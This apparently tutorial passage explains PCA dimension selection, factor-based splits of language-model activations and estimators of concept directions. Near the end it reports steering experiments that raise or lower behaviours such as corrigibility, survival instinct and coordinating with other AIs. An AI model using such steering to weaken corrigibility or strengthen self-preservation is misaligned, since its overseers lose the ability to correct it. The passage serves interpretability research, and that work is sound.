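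*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites a comparison of 20 methods in which parallel analysis and its variants did best. When parallel analysis is wrong, it usually keeps too many components.

Its main weakness is that a very strong component can hide weaker ones, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling preserves the variance of each coordinate, so the variance that came from the strong component now counts as noise. Suppose the first variance in the example were 400 instead of 40, spread evenly over the 33 coordinates. Each coordinate would then have a variance of about 14. With 330 activations, the noise edge of the shuffled data would be about 24, and the components with variances of 20 and 10 would both look like noise. This weakness matters a great deal for activations because extreme activations can easily create a first component of this size.

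The remedy is to subtract the first component once it has passed, then shuffle what remains. This lowers the threshold for the next component, but it can keep too many components, because each subtraction makes it easier for another to pass. Dobriban and Owen therefore raise the threshold again. On human genetic data, they judged that parallel analysis and their own first two variants kept too many components, and that the version with the raised threshold was more accurate but conservative. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of existing versions.

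Reconstructing a signal requires a higher threshold than detecting one. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) studied how best to recover a simple signal from a noisy matrix. For a square matrix, scaled so that the noise edge for singular values is 2, they proved that the best cut-off is 4/√3, or about 2.31. In one of their examples, a true signal of strength 1.7 appears in the data with a singular value of about 2.29. This component is detectable because it is above the noise edge, but it is below the cut-off, and its direction is so inaccurate that including it makes the estimate of the signal worse.

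The Eckart–Young theorem identifies the components that best approximate the data, but these are not necessarily the best estimate of the signal, since the data include noise. For a square matrix with an unknown noise level, Gavish and Donoho keep only the components whose singular values exceed 2.858 times the median singular value. Their proof assumes that the signal occupies a few dimensions and that the noise is equal in all directions, and neither assumption is obviously true of activations.

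The last rule, **stability under resampling**, makes no assumption about the form of the noise. We split the texts into two random halves, run PCA on each half, and keep only the directions that appear in both. The split should be by text, because otherwise tokens from the same text end up in both halves. To compare the two subspaces, we take each component from one half and compute the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace from the other half.

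The first three components in the example would recur. If the analyst kept 28, the last 25 would be an arbitrary choice from thirty equally good directions. Two such choices overlap by 83% on average, which could be mistaken for good agreement, so the overlap has to be compared with its chance level. For k random directions in d dimensions, the chance level is k/d, or 0.24% for ten directions in 4,096.

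Principal components can have stable variances across samples without having stable directions. Wang and colleagues repeated an SVD on five different sets of 10 million tokens and found that no singular value varied by more than about 0.5%, but they did not compare the directions. Resampling a single collection of text also can't show whether the components exist in other collections. The components that Peng and colleagues computed mostly did not recur in other collections, though they could have been perfectly stable within each one.

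Stability is the most relevant of these rules for interpreting a component, because a direction that changes with the sample cannot have a fixed meaning. Parallel analysis is a useful first filter if the analyst has already dealt with extreme activations.

### How many dimensions language-model activations fill

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how many dimensions activations occupy. *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) found that 30 components explained 40% to 90% of the variance in six language models, whose activations have roughly 5,000 coordinates. Lee and Vijayan used 200 prompts, each with five worked examples and a question, for each of six tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals. They collected residual stream activations at every token and layer, scaled each to length 1, and centred them.

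Wang and colleagues reached a very different figure for the residual stream. They centred 10 million activations per measurement, mostly from general text, and excluded those whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Their measure is the effective rank. It divides each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

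The effective rank is d if all d singular values are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero. The effective rank was around 90% of the number of dimensions for the residual stream and MLP outputs, but only about 60% for attention outputs.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. In the example with 33 components, three components explain 70% of the variance, yet the effective rank is 26.6, or 81% of the maximum. The effective rank uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so weak directions count for much more than they do in explained variance. A few strong components and a long tail of weak ones can produce both results.

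The data also differ, because Lee and Vijayan's prompts all follow one template and many of their tokens are the same question and answer markers. The conclusion that 30 components are enough may therefore not hold for ordinary text.

Low-variance components can still affect the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues replaced activations in Llama-3.1-8B with their projections onto the leading components and measured how well the model still predicted text. To recover 99% of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero, they needed 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 97% for the residual stream. Thirty components may therefore summarize the residual stream's variance well but still be too few to replace it in the model.

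Attention outputs seem to have low rank largely because of the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module. The heads write into overlapping subspaces, and the matrix shrinks some directions further.

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as universal, but their own appendix has exceptions. These are the effective ranks they report for middle layers of two Qwen3 models:

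| Model and data | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, general text | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream can be low-rank on narrow datasets, which may explain the result on code but not the one for Qwen3-4B on general text. The result for attention outputs is better supported than the claim that residual streams are always close to full rank.

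### Reading a component

A component is a list of numbers, so interpreting it requires other evidence. The most direct method is to sort the inputs by their score on the component and read those at both ends. Reading some from the middle also helps, because an interpretation that seems plausible from twenty extreme examples may not fit ordinary ones.

A second method is to project the component onto the vocabulary. The analyst multiplies the component by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores, then looks at the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Both lists matter because the component's sign is arbitrary. The method is most reliable near the last layer, since the model applies this matrix only to its final activation.

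The third method is to correlate the scores with labels or other known quantities. For each component, Lee and Vijayan tested whether the score of an answer token was a weighted sum of the scores of the question word and the separator before the answer. They reported R², the share of variance in the answer scores that the weighted sum predicts. The three best results averaged between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 when they shuffled the answers. They also picked the three best results from the shuffled data, so selecting the best results cannot explain the difference. The best components were not always the first ones; in GPT-NeoX-20B, component 9 had a high R² in many layers.

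The meaning of those components is less certain. Shuffling breaks every connection between a question and its answer, including their closeness in the prompt, so a component that tracked position could pass the same test without encoding anything about antonyms. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, and R² fell to 0.09 or less. A property shared by the whole prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation, but position within the prompt remains a possible one.

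Correlations also need a correction for the number of tests. Testing 30 components at each of 35 layers against one label gives 1,050 correlations, and about 50 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

### Checking whether the first component tracks vector length

In Jolliffe and Cadima's fossil teeth data, the first component explains 79% of the variance and represents overall size. Similarly, the first component of activations can represent little more than the length of the vectors.

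In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) had Gemma 3 4B classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, but its scores correlated with the lengths of the activations at r = 0.99995. The high percentage therefore mostly reflected differences in length rather than one dominant distinction between the statements. After Lee scaled every activation to length 1 and repeated the PCA, the first component explained only 26.1%.

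To check whether the first component reflects activation length rather than a concept, researchers can correlate its scores with the lengths of the uncentred activations, then normalise the lengths and run PCA again. The correlation alone is not conclusive, because activations with more of a concept will also be longer if the concept's direction points away from the origin. A component that represents a concept should still correlate with the concept's label after normalisation, though perhaps less strongly.

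A dominant length component can also hide other information in the activations. In Lee's plots of the first two components, the four kinds of statement did not form separate clusters at any of the four layers plotted. Yet linear probes distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, where guessing would give 0.5. PCA picks directions by variance alone, so its first two components can miss a useful direction that a probe finds using labels.

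## Splitting activations by known factors

PCA uses no labels, so a single component may mix several properties of the inputs. If the analyst knows which properties vary and controls how they combine, averaging can separate them. Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) does this for scalar measurements, and the same arithmetic works for vectors because it needs only averages and subtractions.

### One effect for each factor value

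Suppose that the inputs vary in two factors and that the dataset has a balanced design, meaning that every combination of factor values occurs equally often. Each combination is called a cell. With one activation per cell, the split is

h(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + r(i, j)

Here μ is the global mean, a(i) is the effect of value i of the first factor, b(j) is the effect of value j of the second, and r(i, j) is the residual. A third factor would add a third effect.

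As an example, take an invented network that reads four texts differing in topic and language:

| Text | Activation | Topic effect | Language effect | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport, English | (0, 0) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −2.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| sport, French | (0, 4) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 2.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| cooking, English | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0, −2.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| cooking, French | (2, 6) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 2.5) | (0, 0.5) |

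The global mean is (1, 2.5). The cooking texts average (2, 3), so the effect of cooking is (1, 0.5). The French texts average (1, 5), so the effect of French is (0, 2.5).

Changing the topic moves the first coordinate from 0 to 2 in both languages. Switching from English to French raises the second coordinate by 4 in sport texts and by 6 in cooking texts. The result of varying the language with the topic fixed therefore depends on the topic, whereas the factor effects give the average, 5. The residuals of ±0.5 account for the difference between the topics.

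Anthropic's study of emotions in Claude used a balanced design of this kind. Every emotion had the same mix of topics, so the mix cancelled out in the subtraction.

### Why the variances add

The total variance is the average of the squared length of h − μ, and this squared length expands to

|h − μ|² = |a|² + |b|² + |r|² + 2a·b + 2a·r + 2b·r

In a balanced design, the last three terms average to zero:

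1. The effects of each factor average to zero because they are deviations from the global mean. Every a(i) occurs equally often with every b(j), so the average of a·b equals the average of a times the average of b, which is zero.
2. For any fixed i, the activations average μ + a(i) by definition, and the b(j) average zero. The residuals must therefore also average zero over j, and so must a(i)·r(i, j).
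3. The same argument with the factors swapped removes b·r.

This leaves

total variance = variance of a + variance of b + variance of r

In the example, 7.75 = 1.25 + 6.25 + 0.25, so topic accounts for 16.1% of the variance, language for 80.6% and the residual for 3.2%.

The argument also holds for unequal frequencies if the two factors are independent, for instance if 70% of the texts on every topic are in English. If the factors are correlated, plain averages mix their effects, so the analyst has to estimate the effects jointly by regression, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) does for data in which some combinations never occur.

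Each factor's share of the variance depends on the chosen factor values as well as on the network. If we picked two topics twice as far apart, the topic effect would double and its variance would rise from 1.25 to 5. Topic would then account for 43% of the total, even though the network hadn't changed.

### Additive variances without orthogonal directions

In the example, the topic direction (1, 0.5) and the language direction (0, 2.5) are 63 degrees apart (cosine 0.45). Their variances still add exactly because the dot product a·b is 1.25 for two of the texts and −1.25 for the other two, so it averages to zero.

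The residual does not cause the overlap. Subtracting it from each activation leaves (0, −0.5), (0, 4.5), (2, 0.5) and (2, 5.5), which are perfectly additive, but the cosine is still 0.45.

The two directions can even be identical. Suppose one factor adds either 0 or 2 along some direction, and the other adds either 0 or 1 along the same direction. The four activations then lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their variance is 1.25, of which the first factor contributes 1 (80%) and the second 0.25 (20%), with no residual. However, projecting out either factor's direction would remove both factors.

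Statisticians call the terms of an ANOVA split orthogonal, which is easy to misread as a claim about directions in the network. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* that the terms are orthogonal in the sense that the dot product of any two averages to zero over the whole dataset. The proof uses only the balance of the dataset, so the result would also hold for a network with random weights. The variance shares don't show whether a network represents two factors in orthogonal directions.

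### What the residual contains

If each cell has several activations, the residual has two parts:

interaction = cell mean − μ − a(i) − b(j)

within-cell variation = activation − cell mean

The interaction is what a combination of factor values contributes beyond the sum of their separate effects, such as the extra shift for French texts about cooking. Within-cell variation comes from everything else that differs between inputs, such as the particular recipe. The variances of these two parts also add up to the variance of the residual. The two parts cannot be separated when each cell has only one activation, unless the two factors completely determine the input. In that case there is no within-cell variation, and the whole residual is interaction.

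Estimates of the interaction are usually too large because the cell means are uncertain. Suppose the activations in each cell of the example had a variance of 4 around their mean, and we averaged ten per cell. Each cell mean would then have an error variance of 0.4. On average, a quarter of that would end up in the interaction, raising its estimated variance from 0.25 to 0.35.

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) correct for this by randomly splitting the activations into two halves and estimating every effect in each half. They take the dot product of each effect's two estimates instead of the squared length of one. Errors in the two halves are independent, so their dot product averages to zero, while a real effect appears in both halves and still contributes to the result.

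A small residual is also less impressive in a small table. If the cells contained unrelated random vectors, a table with I values of one factor and J of the other would have an expected interaction share of

(I − 1)(J − 1) / (IJ − 1)

For a 2 by 2 table this is a third, so two-thirds of the variance would appear to come from the separate factors even if there were no pattern. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* gives the corresponding figure for its incomplete table as 13/23, or 57%.

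Activations can contain an interaction that is absent from the data. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how words and grammatical classes affected the next token. When word and class contributed separately, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still developed an interaction distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was small, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks. Linear networks cannot introduce an interaction in this way, because a linear function of a sum equals the sum of the function applied to each term.

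### Rendered images

Photographs rarely show every combination of factors equally often. For example, a collection of car photographs may show sports cars mostly from the front and vans mostly from the side. Aubry and Russell (2015) avoided this in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* by rendering images, which let them vary each factor independently. They split the activations of convolutional neural networks, then the standard type for images, into a mean, one effect per factor and a residual.

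Their simplest experiment used a black rectangle of constant area on a white background. They placed it at 36 positions with 12 aspect ratios, which gives 432 images. These are the variance shares for three successive layers of AlexNet, an image classifier that won a major competition in 2012:

| Layer | Position | Aspect ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 49.8% | 9.5% | 40.8% |
| fc6 | 45.1% | 22.3% | 32.6% |
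| fc7 | 33.9% | 37.0% | 29.1% |

Unrelated vectors in a table of this size would give about 8% for position, 3% for aspect ratio and 89% for the residual. The activations at every layer are therefore much more additive than chance would produce. In deeper layers, they depend less on the rectangle's position and more on its shape, which makes sense for a classifier that should recognise an object anywhere in the image.

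Position and shape completely determine each image, so the residual consists entirely of interaction between them. Even at the last layer, 29% of the variance depends on particular combinations of position and shape.

Aubry and Russell then rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, varying the "style" (the particular model, such as one of 1,261 chairs) along with rotation, position or size. Averaged over the five categories and the three viewpoint changes, the viewpoint share in AlexNet fell from 26% at pool5 to 16% at fc7, and the style share rose from 28% to 49%. The residual fell from 45% to 35%.

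The split also made PCA easier to interpret. A plot of the first two components of the original activations mixed viewpoint with style. PCA on the viewpoint effects alone showed how the network arranged the orientations. At pool5, cars facing left were close to cars facing right, while chairs facing left and right were far apart. In AlexNet, about 6 to 8 components explained 95% of the variance in viewpoint effects, compared with roughly 100 to 125 for style.

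Results from rendered images might not apply to photographs, so Aubry and Russell made two checks. First, they used an existing set of photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each. The trends were the same but weaker, with rotation's share of the variance falling only from 35% to 30%. Second, they matched photographs of chairs to the most similar rendered view. The estimated orientation was within 20 degrees of the true one for 60% of photographs at pool5, but for only 26% at fc7. This supports their reading of the variance shares, since viewpoint should be harder to estimate from a layer that represents it less strongly.

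They interpret a small residual as evidence that a layer largely separates the factors. This is correct if "separates" means that the factors' effects add together, but the effects could still lie in the same direction.

### Position and text in language models

A collection of texts of equal length is automatically balanced in two factors: which text a token belongs to, and its position in that text. Every text has exactly one token at each position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, a revision of work from 2023, used this to split transformer activations into

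activation = global mean + position effect + context effect + residual

The position effect averages over all texts at one position. The context effect averages over all positions in one text, so it represents what the text's tokens have in common, such as their topic. They applied the split to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, usually with texts of 512 tokens. They left out the first token and the final layer, where position effects were usually weak.

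When plotted on their first two principal components, the position effects formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, with neighbouring positions close together. More than 500 position effects occupied only about 9 to 13 dimensions, according to a threshold that Donoho and Gavish developed for correlated noise. The shape persisted in BLOOM when the texts were random tokens, so it does not depend on meaningful text.

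Song and Zhong's theorem suggests that the spiral is mostly a consequence of smoothness rather than a special code for position. If the cosine between two position effects changes smoothly with both positions, a few slow waves are enough to approximate the whole pattern, and combinations of slow waves trace curves like the spiral. This smoothness is not guaranteed, since a small transformer trained to add numbers had jagged position effects.

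Context effects clustered by source document. Song and Zhong also measured the cosines between position and context effects. All figures below are averages across layers:

| Model and data | Cosine between contexts, same document | Cosine between contexts, different documents | Cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.039 |
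| BERT, OpenWebText | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| BERT, WikiText | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.043 |
| BLOOM, OpenWebText | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.158 |
| BLOOM, WikiText | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2, OpenWebText | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2, WikiText | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.316 |
| Llama 2, GitHub | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.189 |

Song and Zhong conclude that position and context are nearly orthogonal. The evidence is good for GPT-2 and BERT but weaker for BLOOM and especially for Llama 2. The average cosine in both BLOOM and Llama 2 exceeds the random baseline of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give. The cosine also varies greatly between layers in these two models, with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.27, so position and context probably overlap a lot in some layers.

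The baseline is unclear because the paper describes the last column as average cosines in one place and maximum cosines in another. Random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 0.01 in Llama 2's 4,096. If the figures are averages, GPT-2's are slightly above chance and Llama 2's are 15 to 25 times the chance level.

Extreme activations may explain part of the Llama 2 result. In nearly all the layers measured after the first, the model's position effects on OpenWebText lay almost entirely along a single line rather than a spiral. Dropping the first token would still leave the massive activations at the first full stop or line break in the data. Since these tokens tend to occur early in a text, their activations could dominate the position effects, and any remaining differences between texts could add the same direction to the context effects.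 Filtering out these tokens and repeating the split would test this.

The split helps explain attention. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying their activations through a weight matrix. Splitting each activation into a position part and a remainder gives four terms. Song and Zhong found that in GPT-2, attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the term that compares the two positions, while attention to earlier copies of the same token came from the term that compares the two remainders.

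Position and context leave a lot unexplained. Each cell contains a single token, so the residual includes the effect of that token's identity as well as any interaction between position and context. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual is not negligible and leave its study to later work.

### Recent work on interactions

AlexNet dates from 2012, and Llama 2, the newest model Song and Zhong studied, is several generations old. Researchers still use the same arithmetic, but in 2026 they have paid more attention to the interaction, which the earlier studies mostly treated as a remainder.

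Zhong's later work with two other colleagues separates interaction from within-cell variation. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by one of three hidden tasks. In one experiment, each task was a biased die, so the next token did not depend on the current one. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a set of rules that makes the next token's probabilities depend on the current token. They split the activations at the last position by task and current token, and found these interaction shares of the variance between cells:

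| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | < 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

Within-cell variation was at most 7% of the total in any layer of either experiment, so noise cannot account for the increase. The increase probably comes from the difference between the two prediction problems. A network that predicts dice needs to know only which die it is, whereas in a Markov chain the correct prediction depends on the combination of task and token. Yan and colleagues fairly describe the additive model as holding in most layers, but it hardly holds at all in the last layer of the Markov experiment. If the cell means were unrelated vectors, three tasks and six tokens would give an interaction share of 59%.

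A similar split can show where in a network a property matters most. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) had models write the same 20 programs in several programming languages. In the middle layers, what the program computed accounted for more of the variance than the language did, while the reverse was true in earlier and later layers. This fits the idea that the middle layers represent the computation in a form that the languages share.

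Houghton and colleagues applied the split to words that can be either nouns or verbs, such as "walk". They collected activations for 78 such words in six language models, with at least ten uses of each word as a noun and ten as a verb. The factors were the word and its class, and the interaction was whatever was specific to a combination of the two, such as "walk" as a verb. They first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation to limit the influence of extreme coordinates, so the shares describe the rescaled activations.

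At the deepest layer, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variance between cells, class for 4% to 8%, and the interaction for 10% to 24%. The small share for class is misleading because, with two classes, the class effect is a single direction, while the word effects can spread over 77. With unrelated vectors, class would account for only 0.6% of the variance, and word and interaction for about 50% each.

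Differences between uses of the same word in the same class accounted for 56% to 72% of the total variance. Cells typically had 15 to 19 uses, so without correction, errors in the cell means would add about 2% of the total variance to the interaction. The interaction itself accounted for only 2% to 8% of the total, so it was worth splitting the data into halves to correct for these errors.

The interaction still contained information about class. Houghton and colleagues subtracted the shared class direction from every activation, then trained a probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probes were right 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is possible because the activations for "walk" as a noun and as a verb can differ along a direction specific to that word. Subtracting a factor's effect therefore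 does not remove all information about the factor.

In the same study, the variances of the word effects, class effects and interaction add up by construction, even though their directions are not orthogonal. Less than 1% of the squared length of the word effects lay along the class direction, though this was still 4 to 13 times the chance level. The interaction was far from orthogonal to the other effects, with 11% to 24% of its squared length inside the subspace that the word and class effects span, compared with at most 6% by chance.

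Arora and colleagues found a case in which the interaction contained the answer to the model's task. Their prompts described a conference running from one month to another and asked when an equally long period starting in a third month would end. For example, if the conference runs from January to March, a period starting in May ends in July. They varied the three months independently, giving 12³ = 1,728 combinations, and split the activation at the last token into single-month effects, pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction.

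The gap between the first two months cannot appear in any single-month effect. Whatever the first month is, averaging over all twelve second months includes every gap from 0 to 11 once, counting around the calendar. This removes anything that depends only on the gap, so the gap has to appear in the interaction between the two months. Likewise, the answer can appear only in the three-way interaction.

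In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found that the interaction between the first two months depended mainly on the gap between them. Around layers 17 and 18, the three-way interaction grew sharply and began to depend mainly on the answer. They excluded prompts in which any two months were the same, because the unusually large interactions in these prompts could have dominated the measurements.

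The model also relied on these interactions. Subtracting the pairwise interaction around layer 15, or the three-way interaction from layer 18 onwards, greatly reduced accuracy. Replacing the activation in later layers with only the global mean and the three-way interaction made the model more accurate than it was unmodified. An analyst who kept only the three single-month effects and treated the rest as noise would have discarded the information about the answer.

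The other two pairwise interactions also depended on the gaps between their months, but subtracting them barely changed the accuracy, so a regular pattern alone was not enough to show that the model used an interaction.

The main drawback of this approach is that it needs many prompts. A complete split of p factors with 12 values each needs 12ᵖ combinations, so a fourth month would raise the number from 1,728 to 20,736.

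## Extracting the direction of a single concept

Many studies need only one direction, such as the direction for refusal or anger, rather than a complete split by factors. Two sets of inputs are enough to find it, one with the concept and one without.

Researchers often build the two sets in pairs. For example, they take a multiple-choice question about how an AI system should behave, append the answer that shows a certain behaviour, and make a second copy with the opposite answer. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations at the last token of the two copies of question i, their difference is

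dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ

The two copies share their topic and wording, so whatever these add to the activation cancels.

### Four estimators

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare four ways of turning such pairs into a direction:

| Estimator | Definition | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | average of all the dᵢ | contrastive activation addition |
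| Component of differences | first principal component of the dᵢ | representation engineering |
| Component of pooled activations | first principal component of all h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ together | variant of representation engineering |
| Classifier weights | weights of a linear classifier trained to tell h⁺ᵢ from h⁻ᵢ | inference-time intervention |

The difference of means has a definite length and sign, because adding it to the average h⁻ gives the average h⁺. It can be computed without pairs, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairs are still useful because they guarantee both sets contain the same questions.

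A principal component has length 1 and an arbitrary sign, so the analyst has to choose a length and a sign before steering with it. Classifier weights have a sign but no natural length, so inference-time intervention scales them to a length equal to the standard deviation of the activations along their direction.

### How a principal component can miss the concept

Suppose that the desired answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half. The activation at the last token then depends on the letter as well as on the behaviour. In this invented example, the behaviour shifts the first coordinate by 2, and the letter A raises the second coordinate by 3 compared with B:

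| Desired answer | Difference | After centring | After reversing the last two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) |
| B | (2, −3) | (0, −3) | (2, −3) |
| A | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2, −3) |
| B | (2, −3) | (0, −3) | (−2, 3) |

The letter effects cancel in the average, so the difference of means is (2, 0), the shift caused by the behaviour. Centring subtracts this vector from every difference and leaves only the letter effects, so the first principal component is (0, 1), orthogonal to the shift. If the letters had no effect, every difference would be (2, 0), every centred difference would be zero, and there would be no first component. Im and Li make the same point about the ideal case in which all the differences are equal.

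One remedy is to reverse the signs of randomly chosen differences, as in the last column. The mean of the differences is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. Reversing a sign doesn't change the matrix of products, since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. With s for the shift and C for the covariance matrix of the original differences, PCA now analyses

average of ddᵀ = C + ssᵀ

Uncentred PCA on activations analyses a sum of the same form, but with an unwanted global mean term in place of the s term that the analyst is looking for here.

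The term ssᵀ adds variance equal to the squared length of the shift, which is 4. The letter effect has a variance of 3² = 9, so the first component is still the letter direction. If the letter moved the second coordinate by only 1, its variance would be 1 and the first component would be the shift direction. Random sign flips keep the concept in the data, but PCA returns it first only if its variance is larger than that of every nuisance effect.

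A weaker nuisance can still tilt the first component away from the shift if it isn't orthogonal to the shift. A nuisance with a variance of 1 along a direction 45 degrees from the shift tilts the component by 7 degrees. The difference of means stays exact because the nuisance averages to zero.

Pooling the activations makes the concept's direction harder to find with PCA. Each activation differs from the midpoint of its pair by half of dᵢ, so the shift contributes a variance of only 4/4 = 1 and the letters contribute 9/4 = 2.25. The differences between questions, which had cancelled within pairs, now add their full variance. Pooled components are most useful for exploring activations when no labels are available.

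### Steering with each estimator

Im and Li tested the four estimators on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They computed the vectors from residual stream activations at layer 13 and added each one to the activations while the model answered held-out multiple-choice questions. They used a validation set to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. They also repeated the test with negative multipliers, which should make the behaviour less common.

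Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour when they added the vector, then the percentage when they subtracted it:

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Component of differences | Component of pooled activations | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 48 / 34 | 52 / 14 |
| Corrigibility | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 | 82 / 34 |
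| One-boxing | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 28 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 | 80 / 48 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 | 36 / 16 |
| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 | 44 / 26 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 56 / 48 | 54 / 30 |

(Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction, and one-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.)

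The difference of means gave the best result for every behaviour in both directions. It gave 90% on corrigibility, compared with 68% for the principal component of the differences, and 80% on self-awareness, compared with 32%. For refusal, the principal component of the differences gave 64% whether Im and Li added or subtracted it, so it had no measurable effect on the choice of answer.

One explanation is that the principal components point in the wrong direction. The plots for corrigibility support this, because the two sets of activations separate along the difference of means and the classifier weights, but not along either principal component. Im and Li suggest that this happens because the direction of greatest variance doesn't match the direction of the behaviour. Answer letters could easily cause such a mismatch, as in the example above.

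Length may also explain part of the gap. Both principal components had length 1 and the multiplier never exceeded 3, so the added vector was at most 3 units long, however far apart the two sets were. The difference of means kept its natural length. Im and Li note this problem for the classifier, whose vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter. A comparison at equal lengths would show how much of the advantage comes from direction.

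The experiment also provides little evidence about the version with random sign flips, because Im and Li define the component of differences as the direction of greatest variance among the differences. This is the centred version, which is the most likely to lose the shift.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Im and Li also prove that the difference of means is the optimal steering vector. Their criterion is the average squared distance between h⁺ and the steered activation h⁻ + v. For any vector v, this splits into two terms:

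average of |dᵢ − v|² = average of |dᵢ − s|² + |s − v|²

The first term doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero when v equals s, so the best choice of v is s, the difference of means. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error, and it holds for any pairs whose means are finite.

The theorem is about distances in activation space, not behaviour. If the direction s had no effect on a network's output, s would still be optimal under this criterion, but steering with it would do nothing. Squared error also weights every direction equally, although a network's output may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. The theorem gives a reason to try the difference of means first, but the evidence for using it comes from the steering results.

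The results are less one-sided for free-form answers. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding and subtracting each vector. The difference of means had the largest effect on four of the seven behaviours and the classifier on the other three. On corrigibility, the classifier changed the rating by 7.6 points and the difference of means by 2.3.

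On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while adding the classifier weights raised it by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li suggest that a vector learned by moving negative examples towards positive ones may not work for examples that are already positive.

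The largest of these losses are hard to reconcile with the main results. For corrigibility, the loss was 44 points, yet the desired answer's average probability over all questions was 86%. If both figures came from the same steering strength, the unsteered model must have preferred the desired answer on at most a third of the questions. But the pooled component barely affected the model and left 62% of answers correct, which suggests that the unsteered model did so much more often. The two measurements may have used different steering strengths.

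### Reading a concept and adding it

A classifier first learns something very close to the difference of means. If logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero, it assigns every example a probability of one half, so the first update adds the positive activations and subtracts the negative ones. When the two sets are equally large, the result is proportional to the difference of means.

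Later updates also take the covariance into account. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix C, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to C⁻¹s, where s is the shift between the class means. Suppose the shift is (2, 0), both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class, and their covariance is 0.8. The weights are then proportional to (1, −0.8). The class means are 3.3 standard deviations apart along these weights, compared with 2 along the shift itself, because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first.

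The classifier weights are therefore better for detecting the concept. But adding (1, −0.8) to an activation would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. The probe for "cat" and the direction for "cat" differed in the same way in the earlier example of overlapping features.

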